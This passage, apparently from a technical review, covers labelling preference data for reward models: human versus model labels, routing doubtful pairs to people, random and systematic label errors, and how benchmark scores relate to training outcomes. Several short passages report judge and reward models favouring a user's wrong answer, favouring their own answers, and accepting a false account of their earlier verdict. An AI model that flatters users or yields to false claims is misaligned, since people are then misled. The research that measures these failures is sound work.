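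The second stage covered the remaining 39 million or so pairs and involved no hand labelling. The team kept a pair if its existing label matched the prediction of the best reward model from the first stage. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. The team also trained a "gold" reward model on the human-labelled pairs alone. A second filter kept a pair only if its label matched the gold model's prediction and that of either the language-model judges or the best first-stage model. About five million pairs passed this filter without needing notes or new labels.

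When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed. With two older Skywork reward models as the filter, people agreed with 71% and 60%. At 86% agreement, people would still dispute about one in seven of the kept labels, or more than three million pairs, if the sample is representative.

### Which gains came from people

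The team tested an early 16-million-pair version of the data by training reward models on different versions of the labels. The scores are averages over several public benchmarks.

| Treatment of the labels | At the start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kept as they were | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Models alone drop bad pairs | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Models alone drop or reverse them | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
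| People and models drop bad pairs | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| People and models drop or reverse them | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

By the last round, filtering by models alone had added 2.0 points, and human guidance had added another 4.8. Reversing the labels that the filter rejected added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it. Doubt about a label is enough reason to drop the pair, but reversing the label helps only if it is wrong.

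Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage did not improve the starting model. However, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 filtered pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters.

In an analysis of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled pairs as examples raised it by 0.9 points, less than human filtering did, but this method is much cheaper to apply to millions of pairs.

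However, people contributed little when they worked unaided, and most of what the project calls the human contribution came from people working with models. In another test, the starting model scored 71.0. Labels from annotators who had only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4, the models' notes raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and differences between the sets alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from unaided labelling may be chance.

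Agreement with the project's final human labels shows a similar pattern. On objective pairs, language models alone matched those labels 75% of the time, people without language models 81%, and language models guided by human labels and retrieved examples 93%. The comparison is biased toward the combined method because the people who produced the reference labels used the same kinds of tools.

It is unclear how much of the gain from human labels applies to code and mathematics, because the results of these tests are only averages over all subjects. The developers found language models more reliable than their annotators in both subjects, because few annotators were experts. A vote among all the project's judge models also scored higher than its best reward model on the two benchmarks that test correctness, by 89.6 to 87.2 on PPE Correctness and 87.8 to 83.4 on JudgeBench. The reward model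 scored higher on the other five, which depend more on taste and style. The project left the strongest reasoning models of 2025 out of the large-scale labelling because of their cost, so filtering by models alone would probably do better today.

### How many model labels equal one human label

Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that a human label cost about 11 times as much as a model's. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the ratio much higher. They estimate $1.30 for a human-labelled pair and $0.01 for a synthetic chat pair, including the cost of writing the answers. A synthetic summary pair cost $0.02.

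They spent equal budgets on each kind of data and used it to train three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen answers and then trained on the pairs with DPO. A model judge compared the results with reference answers. On chat, the synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, and then the gains levelled off. Human-labelled pairs helped little at budgets of up to $1,000, which buys 769 pairs, but at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, human-labelled pairs did not match the synthetic data at any budget tested.

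In chat, the 10,000 human-labelled pairs did about as well as 20,000 to 40,000 synthetic pairs, which cost $200 to $400. One human-labelled pair was therefore worth roughly two to four synthetic ones, at about 130 times the price. This ratio no longer applies once there are so many synthetic pairs that more from the same models add almost nothing.

Part of the synthetic data's advantage in this experiment may come from better answers rather than better labels. The models learned to write from the chosen answers, and some of the human-labelled sets contain answers from much older models. The experiment included no code, mathematics or reward models.

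A similar price gap appears in hate-speech detection, where labels are categories rather than preferences. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), 25,000 model labels cost $29, while 530 human labels cost $44. The model labels produced clearly better classifiers in three of four cases, even though the method had selected the human-labeled examples for being especially informative.

Simply mixing human-labelled and synthetic data didn't help. Banerjee and colleagues split a $13,000 budget between the two, spending 95% to 99% on human labels. Even with 95% spent on human labels, synthetic chat pairs outnumber human-labelled ones by nearly seven to one. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B won between 52% and 56% of its comparisons after training on a mixture, 59% after training on human-labelled pairs alone, and 72% at its best with synthetic pairs alone. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned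 a judge model, the Self-Taught Evaluator, on human-labelled pairs first, the result was not clearly better than with synthetic data alone.

Mixing human and model labels treats them as equally reliable. The human labels can instead be used to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge prefers the longer program in 70% of pairs, but people who voted on 1,000 of those pairs preferred it only 55% of the time. The estimate for the whole set then falls by 15 points, without anyone labelling the rest. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) reports that correcting judge bias with human-labelled data works better than mixing. *ABC-Align* (2026) applies a correction to reward-model training in which only 1% to 10% of the pairs have human labels. Such a correction removes an average bias but can't identify which individual labels are wrong.

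### Sending people the pairs that models get wrong

Routing means deciding, for each item, whether a person or a model should label it. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chat and summary pairs. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels then scored the same pairs. If GPT-4o chose answer A but the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.9, the label conflicts with what the reward model learned from the rest of the data and is probably wrong.

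The method reverses the labels with the strongest conflicts and sends the next most doubtful pairs to people. For the next round, it leaves out other doubtful pairs and repeats each human label several times so that the many model labels don't outweigh it. The reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on chat, with human labels on 6% of the pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on summaries, with human labels on 7%. The same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly, and repeating the rounds without people left accuracy on chat at about 75%.

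These accuracies are surprisingly high for chat. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% rate of agreement between people on helpfulness in the same dataset, so the labels in Xu and colleagues' test were probably more consistent than ordinary human votes. Language models trained with DPO on the routed labels beat their starting model in 58.1% of chat comparisons, compared with 55.7% for models trained only on human labels and 49.2% for those trained only on GPT-4o's labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their filtering also removed some noisy human labels.

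Routing can also use the judge's confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with a model that checked the facts in 1,918 sentences from chatbot answers. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched. Human labels replaced the model's on the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of people 71.3%, so the replacement raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. People alone scored 80.6% on the full set, so having them label everything would have been less accurate and more expensive.

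Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also had the model's search results. Adding the model's verdict and confidence made people rely on the model too much. Skywork's annotators sometimes had a model's verdict on each answer before they decided, so the human labels may repeat some of the models' mistakes.

Routing helps only if people outperform the model on the cases where it is unsure, and those cases may be hard for everyone. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of text and audio, found that people agreed less with each other when models' ratings did not separate two answers. Such pairs may need several human votes each, and those in code and mathematics may need an expert.

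*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to label data as cheaply as possible while keeping the error rate below a set limit. A quick model labels the items with low uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those with moderate uncertainty, and people label the most uncertain ones. The method tests many pairs of uncertainty thresholds on a sample with known answers and picks the cheapest pair for which a cautious estimate of the error rate stays below the limit.

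With an error limit of 5%, the method cut the cost of labelling MATH-500 by 78.5%, with an average error of 4.0%. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, it saved 86.5% with an error of 3.3%. These savings exclude the cost of the known answers needed to set the boundaries and assume that an expert costs as much as 32,768 tokens of model output. The labels are answers to problems, not preferences, so it remains to be shown that the method works as well on preference pairs.

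### What specialists' labels add

HelpSteer3-Preference tests what people contribute on their own, since its annotators could not use language models. It has 40,476 pairs. For the coding pairs, Wang and colleagues told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on different parts of the data. Skywork-Preference, in the last row, is an older mixture of human and model labels.

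| Training pairs | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 71.4 | 65.5 | 54.8 |
| Science, technology and mathematics only | 79.9 | 68.5 | 66.7 |
| General, science and code | 84.5 | 69.3 | 66.7 |
| Languages other than English only | 82.4 | 66.8 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Preference | 69.3 | 60.6 | 57.1 |

A reward model trained only on HelpSteer3's coding pairs got 23 of JudgeBench's 42 coding problems right, fewer than a model trained on any other single part of the dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because JudgeBench and RM-Bench reward only correct code, while HelpSteer3's annotators also rewarded comments and style. The model's scores across all of RM-Bench support this explanation. It was right on 94.0% of pairs in which the better answer was also longer or better formatted, but on only 52.2% of pairs in which the worse answer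 was.

Labels from tests don't reflect this attention to comments and style. When the team used the reward model trained on general, science and code pairs to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Llama's score on coding requests in WildBench, a benchmark of realistic user tasks, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Training with an earlier reward model from the same company raised it to 57.6.

The Skywork team's comparison of public datasets shows the same division. The team trained the same kind of reward model on each dataset and tested each model on human votes and on pairs with a known correct answer.

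| Training set | Who or what labelled it | Human votes | Known answers | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | People | 65.5 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 68.8 |
| AceCoder's pairs | Tests | 56.6 | 59.7 | 65.0 |
| All public sets together | Mixed | 65.5 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Reward models trained on HelpSteer3's human labels were far better at predicting human votes than those trained on AceCoder's pairs, but no better at recognizing correct answers. Training on GPT-4's labels from UltraFeedback worked about as well overall as training on human labels, though UltraFeedback also has many more pairs.

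A reward model can still learn to recognize correct code from human labels if it works through the problem first. Wang and colleagues trained a generative reward model on the general, science and code pairs, and it judged 36 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs correctly, compared with 28 for the scalar model. The generative model started from a different base model that could already reason at length, so the labels account for only part of its accuracy.

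## How wrong labels change the reward model

Even careful filtering leaves some wrong labels. Random errors weaken what a reward model learns, but the model learns a false preference when the errors follow a pattern.

### Random errors shrink the score gaps

Suppose that experts would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and that each label then flips with probability e, whatever the answers are like. The probability that a label favours A becomes

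q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that fits these labels perfectly scores A higher by ln[q / (1 − q)]. The table shows how wrong labels change a true preference of 0.95. Ordering two nearly equal answers as reliably as with clean labels takes roughly 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, and the last column gives this multiple.

| Flip rate e | Learned preference q | Score gap | Pairs needed |
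|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 2.94 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.82 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 25 |

Suppose each label is flipped at random with probability e. Let p be the probability that the correct label prefers the first of two responses, and q the probability that the label after flipping does. Then q − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). If e is below 0.5, a reward model that fits the flipped labels still ranks the two responses in the same order, but with a smaller gap between their scores.

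In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect by randomly swapping a growing share of the labels in Anthropic's public chat comparisons and training two small reward models on them. The average score gap halved at 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with two billion. The formula predicts that the gap halves at 25% for nearly equal answers and at about 15% for a true preference of 0.95, so the larger model's gap shrank somewhat more slowly than a perfect fit's would.

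Accuracy on held-out pairs was a weak indicator of wrong labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. At 50%, the labels carry no information, but the model's scores still correlated with answer length, at 0.39 compared with 0.16 for clean labels. When this reward model was used to choose among up to 64 answers, the model trained on clean labels rated its choices no better than random picks, although its own scores kept rising with the number of candidates.

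Random label errors seem to reduce a reward model's accuracy more on reasoning than on safety. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced at random and 75.7% with half replaced. When the share replaced rose from a quarter to half, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.9% on reasoning but only from 88.5% to 87.8% on safety.

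Real labelling errors are rarely spread so evenly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Similarly, Zhu, Xu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter judge rose steadily with its confidence on sets of code, mathematics and mixed pairs.

Errors on close pairs also appear to do more damage. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs. It reversed its preference on 23% when the swapped labels were on the 30% with the largest gaps. Swapping every close pair is an extreme test, because a judge that guessed would get only about half of them wrong.

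### Systematic errors become part of the score

Suppose that a labeller favours the longer of two equally good programs 70% of the time. A reward model that fits these labels adds ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 to the longer program's score. Suppose also that a short program is better than a long one and would win 65% of comparisons without this bias. Its higher quality adds ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62 to its score. The longer, worse program therefore scores 0.23 higher, and the model predicts that it will win 56% of the time.

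Collecting more labels from the same labeller makes the estimate of the 0.85 bonus more precise but doesn't remove the bonus. Even a slight bias changes the scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns human raters whose judgments shift in the same direction, gives the example of a preference that moves from 0.50 to 0.53. This shift adds 0.12 to the score gap.

*ABC-Align* describes a simulation that can be used to compare random and biased labelling errors at the same rate. Each answer has 20 numerical features, and its true score is a weighted sum of them. The biased labeller adds a fixed vector to the true weights. If that vector is as long as the vector of true weights and at right angles to it, the labeller misorders a quarter of all pairs. A reward model could still learn the true order from enough data if 25% of the labels were flipped at random, but if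 trained on the biased labels, it would learn the labeller's weights and misorder a quarter of new pairs too.

A bias is hardest to detect when the irrelevant feature usually accompanies the relevant one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formula for two normally distributed features with correlation ρ. The share of pairs in which one answer is ahead on the first feature and behind on the second is

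1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

If correctness and length are uncorrelated, the longer solution is the less correct one in half of the pairs, but at a correlation of 0.9 this falls to 14%. A reward model has to learn the difference between correctness and length from these pairs, which are also the ones a length-biased labeller gets wrong.

### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

*One Bias After Another* measured length bias in five reward models on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each GSM8K problem 100 times, and one correct and one incorrect solution were kept per problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is short or padded.

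None of the five did. An older model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct solutions were short, but usually preferred padded correct solutions to incorrect ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose a wrong solution when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

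The project found two other biases in tests that included mathematics and general knowledge. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that the models had otherwise judged correctly. The five models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

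The evidence for code is less controlled. CodeScaler and the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 both tended to err towards longer answers, but neither result isolates the effect of length, because longer answers also differ in other ways, such as formatting.

### When the judge wrote one of the answers

A judge may favour its own answers because it finds them familiar or because they are better. Mathematics and code let researchers tell these causes apart. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on MATH500, the programming set MBPP+ and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

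Most of the self-preference was justified. On the MATH500 pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when only the other answer was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. This rate was 73% on MMLU, and it ranged from about 50% to 75% for the large models on MBPP+. Reasoning before the verdict reduced these rates, and models trained to reason at length had the lowest.

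The 86% may reflect the judge repeating its own mistakes rather than favouring its own solutions. In the dice problem, a model that ignores the order of the two dice gets 2/21, and it will probably choose 2/21 over 1/9 whoever wrote the solution. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then only the difference between how often the judge chooses its own wrong answer and how often it chooses the other model's.

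When this control was applied to four earlier studies, with data that included MATH-500 and MBPP+, about half of the reported biases were no longer statistically significant. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, but this was only 6.5 points above the control. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 30.0%, which was 6.5 points below the control, so it judged its own answers more harshly than others'. Some bias remained elsewhere, such as 22.9 points for a Gemma model on general requests.

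The label is wrong under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Switching to another judge can remove favouritism, but correcting a shared mistake requires a judge that can solve the problem or a check that doesn't depend on a judge.

### Judges related to the model that wrote the data

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the trained copies.

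The leakage score is based on how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate exceeds it by 10 points, or 20%. The score averages this percentage over both judges' students.

With GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% for the Mistral students and 27.9% for the Qwen students. With GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so the effect doesn't occur with every pair of models. Li, Sun and colleagues then used the Mistral students to test different relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

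| Relation of the writing model to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges recognized their own students' answers about as often as they would have by guessing. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers carry traces of their source.

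In the version most relevant to preference data, the related model supplied only comparisons, the students learned from them with DPO, and the score fell to 5.2%. Labels alone seem to transmit a judge's preferences much less than full answers do.

Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on programming questions. The programming questions came from general chat benchmarks, where a judge can reward style as well as working code. The study didn't train reward models, but the same problem can affect their evaluation. For example, GPT-4 labelled much of the training data for UltraFeedback's reward model and then judged the answers that model chose.

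### Shortcuts and leaked test questions

A reward model can learn the wrong thing even if every label is right. Skywork's first public preference set had about 80,000 pairs, many of them from the synthetic Magpie datasets. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), its developers used an older reward model's scores to select 59,539 Magpie pairs, of which 50% were mathematics and 14% coding.

Chen and colleagues, who built RM-R1, found a flaw in the pairs from one source, Magpie Ultra. The rejected answers consistently contained a marker that opens a turn in a chat transcript, and the chosen answers didn't. The rejected answers also tended to span several turns, while the chosen ones had one. The roughly 24,000 Magpie Ultra pairs made up about 30% of the set and mostly covered mathematics and code.

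A reward model can classify all of these pairs by finding the marker, without assessing the mathematics. It then gives the labelled outcome a probability near 1, the gradient falls almost to zero, and the model learns almost nothing more from the pairs. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source would be excellent. Chen and colleagues removed every Magpie Ultra pair before training.

Wu notes that a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback's ratings, and that correcting them changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

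Benchmark contamination, in which test questions enter the training data, can hide such faults by raising scores. If 20% of a benchmark's pairs have leaked, a reward model with a true accuracy of 90% that has memorized them all will score 92%. A two-point gain is enough to change the order of the leading models on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues mark several Skywork models' RewardBench scores as possibly contaminated, including one of 93.8%, but the mark does not show how much, if at all, contamination raised them.

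Synthetic data makes contamination harder to rule out, because a model that has seen a test question may reproduce it in new words when asked to write a task. A search for identical text won't find the reworded question. A fresh test set is safer, particularly one with problems written after all the models involved were trained.

### Labelling data for a successor

A reward model can label new pairs for training a successor, which then replaces it. This can remove random errors. If a 20% flip rate has reduced a true preference probability of 0.95 to 0.77, the first model still scores the better answer higher, so it labels every such pair correctly.

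The same step amplifies systematic errors. In the length example above, the first model gives the longer, worse program a 56% chance of winning. If it always marks the higher-scoring program as chosen, the longer one wins 100% of these pairs in its successor's training data. Soft labels would keep the figure at 56%, but a successor that only copies the first model's probabilities learns nothing new about which program is better.

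In the West-of-N experiments, labelling random pairs this way slightly lowered accuracy on summaries, while using only the best and worst of 64 samples raised it. Pace and colleagues also repeated the best-and-worst procedure, using each new reward model to choose pairs for training the next and keeping equal numbers of human-labelled and new pairs. Repetition reduced the gain in accuracy on held-out human pairs but further improved the answers that the reward model picked from 64. The human pairs mostly contained answers unlike the policy's own, which may explain why the accuracy gain shrank while the picked answers improved.

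Those tests covered summaries, where human labels kept the model from drifting. Without an outside check, a model can drift, as ZeroCoder's selection of programs and the Self-Taught Evaluator's judgments of reasoning sometimes did. A small check can be enough, since ZeroCoder needed only ten trusted problems to readjust its selection rule.

Repeated labelling can also make the data less varied. If a project discards the least certain 20% of its pairs in each of five rounds, only about a third of the original pairs remain, mostly those that the first model already labelled with high confidence. New samples from the current policy can replace the lost pairs, but a policy trained to maximise the reward model's scores may write increasingly similar answers. Pace and colleagues observed a related shift within a single round. As the number of samples grew, the best and worst answers became less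 typical of the policy, although they were still far more likely under it than the answers in the human-labelled pairs.

### Filters and corrected losses

Keeping only the labels on which two judges agree works well if their mistakes are independent. If each judge is wrong on 20% of pairs, they agree on 68% of pairs, and about 6% of the agreed labels are wrong. If half of those errors instead come from both judges misreading the same questions, they agree on 82% of pairs, and 14% of the agreed labels are wrong. Combining different kinds of evidence, as the Qwen team did with rollouts and a judge, can therefore be more useful than adding a similar judge.

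A project with only one judge can filter pairs by the judge's confidence. Pace and colleagues found that dropping uncertain pairs improved both accuracy and best-of-64 selection on summaries. This filter still keeps pairs that the judge labels wrongly with high confidence.

Another approach keeps all the labels and changes the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO, which applies equally to the Bradley-Terry loss of a reward model. If L₊ is the ordinary loss with the label as given and L₋ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

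loss = [(1 − e) · L₊ − e · L₋] / (1 − 2e)

With the scores of 2.0 and 0.5 from the first section, L₊ is 0.20 and L₋ is 1.70. At a flip rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.30 when the label is right and 2.20 when it is wrong. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, which is the loss a clean label would give.

The correction is exact only on average. For any single pair, the loss keeps falling without limit as the model scores the response labeled better further above the other, so a model trained for too long can still memorize wrong labels. The correction also requires a good estimate of e, and it is undefined at e = 0.5, where its denominator is zero.

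A judge's error rate may depend on whether the better answer comes first or second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that such uneven flips are equivalent to even ones if each answer is equally likely to come first. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of pairs when the first answer is better and on 30% when the second is. Shuffling the order turns this position bias into a random error rate of 20%. Shuffling doesn't remove length bias, because an answer keeps its length wherever it appears. A single flip rate can't describe length bias either, because the wrong labels tend to favour the longer answer.

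### Removing a known bias

If the label comes from tests or an answer check, a project can keep length from predicting it by choosing equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter answer is correct. With a judge's labels, this balancing may remove a real signal, because a longer answer is sometimes better for being complete. Some newer reward models overcorrect for length and penalize correct but long solutions.

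*One Bias After Another* instead removes the bias after training. The project averages the reward model's internal representations of the padded solutions, subtracts the average for the short ones, and scales the result to a direction d of length 1. It then replaces each representation h with

h′ = h − (d · h) d

before the model calculates its score. This deletes whatever part of h lies along the length direction. On new GSM8K problems with 64 solutions each, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct choices rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so length had caused few of the mistakes. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 slipped from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method did not work for agreement with the user, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to agree when the user was right.

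The simplest precaution against preference leakage is to use a judge from a different model family. Where that isn't possible, a few human labels can help. Li, Sun and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons that included answers from GPT-4's students. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students 17.8 points more often than it wrongly favoured other models. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate labelled set reduced this gap to 7.3 points, and asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the gap to 15.6. Paraphrasing the answers raised it slightly, to 18.7, although in another test, rewriting answers to neutralize their style had roughly halved leakage between GPT and Gemini.

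### Auditing a sample by hand

Human checks of a small part of the data can reveal a serious problem. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 400 is enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. But the overall rate doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. To tell them apart, auditors have to compare error rates between groups, such as pairs where the labeller chose the longer answer and pairs where it chose the shorter one. A labeller that prefers the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time will choose it in about 140 of 200 such pairs, compared with about 100 for an unbiased labeller.

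Auditors should also judge the answers before they see the existing label. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some defended the rejected answer in detail.

Asking a model to review its own verdict is no safer. Wu told 15 models, in a calm tone, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false account 1.5% of the time when its reasoning was included, but 51.7% of the time when the conversation contained only its earlier verdict.

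## Choosing and training answers with the reward model

Auditing labels checks only the training data, so developers also test the reward model itself, in three ways. The test that takes the least compute is accuracy on held-out pairs, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better answer higher. Best-of-N is a harder test because the model has to score a good answer above every bad one in a group. Reinforcement learning is the hardest because the policy adapts to the scores and starts producing answers unlike any in the training pairs. It also takes the most compute, so developers often choose a reward model by its pair accuracy and find out later how it behaves in reinforcement learning.

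### Three benchmarks and their latest scores

RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Its pairs cover chat, safety and reasoning, including mathematics and code. The mathematics pairs are the two-solution test mentioned alongside AceMath, where writing style can reveal which solution is correct.

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed that clue by having GPT-4o write both answers. They sampled its answers to each problem until they had a right one and a wrong one, checking them with reference answers for 529 mathematics problems and unit tests for 228 programming tasks. GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: brief, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per problem. In three of them, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. On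 those three, the leading reward model at the time, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right answer only 28.4% of the time in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its questions from real conversations with chatbots, so that few models would have seen them. Most questions have four answers, only one of them right, so guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has 183 mathematics questions, including some from physics and chemistry, but no separate part for code. One part uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

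*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares generative reward models with seven billion parameters and reports the newest detailed scores for mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | RewardBench, maths | RewardBench, code | RewardBench 2, maths | RM-Bench, maths | RM-Bench, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 62.6 | 86.4 | 39.9 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
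| RISE-Judge | 99.3 | 89.7 | 54.6 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek base | 90.6 | 87.0 | 67.8 | 84.1 | 56.5 |
| RM-OPD, DeepSeek base | 95.8 | 95.0 | 79.2 | 91.3 | 60.6 |

RISE-Judge is almost perfect on the mathematics pairs in RewardBench but no better than an untrained judge on those in RM-Bench. Code on RM-Bench is hard for all four models. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 did better, scoring 74.1% on code, so size seems to help. On RewardBench 2, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.8% in mathematics in 2025, ahead of every trained reward model in that comparison.

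RM-OPD's training also shows that judging skills can interfere with one another. Su and colleagues first trained separate judges for mathematics, code and safety, then used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an assessment and the specialist judge for that subject shows, word by word, where it would have chosen differently. A model trained by reinforcement learning on all three subjects at once scored 87.9% on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, 3.4 points lower.

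A high score on RewardBench is now weak evidence that a reward model is good. Themis-RM-8B and Skywork's 8B model score about one point apart on it, but Paul and colleagues found them 11 points apart on RewardBench 2. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 16 of the 20 leading models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

### How well pair accuracy predicts the rest

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question in mathematics, code and other subjects. The correlation between a model's score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores on the mathematics part of the benchmark predicted the quality of choices in both mathematics and code especially well.

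The experiment's design probably raised the correlation, since the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality. Malik and colleagues also used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of the 16 right that choosing among them mattered less. When reward models are similar in quality, their order on a benchmark can reverse in best-of-N selection, as it did between ProcessBench and best-of-8 selection when the Qwen team compared step labels.

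Benchmark scores were much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Four of the 17 reward models show the range of results.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family as the policy, highest score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
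| Same family, moderate score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama-based, highest score overall | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Training with a very bad reward model ruined the policy, but above a benchmark score of about 50, higher scores did not lead to a better policy. The reward model with the highest score was also the best at choosing answers, but barely improved the policy when used for training. It was built on a different model from the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that such a mismatch hurt training even when they changed the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They advise copying the training recipe of a leading reward model and applying it to a model from the policy's own family.

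Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the improvement from reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the prompts used in training predicted the improvement better. A developer can therefore learn more from a small set of labelled answers from the current policy than from a public ranking.

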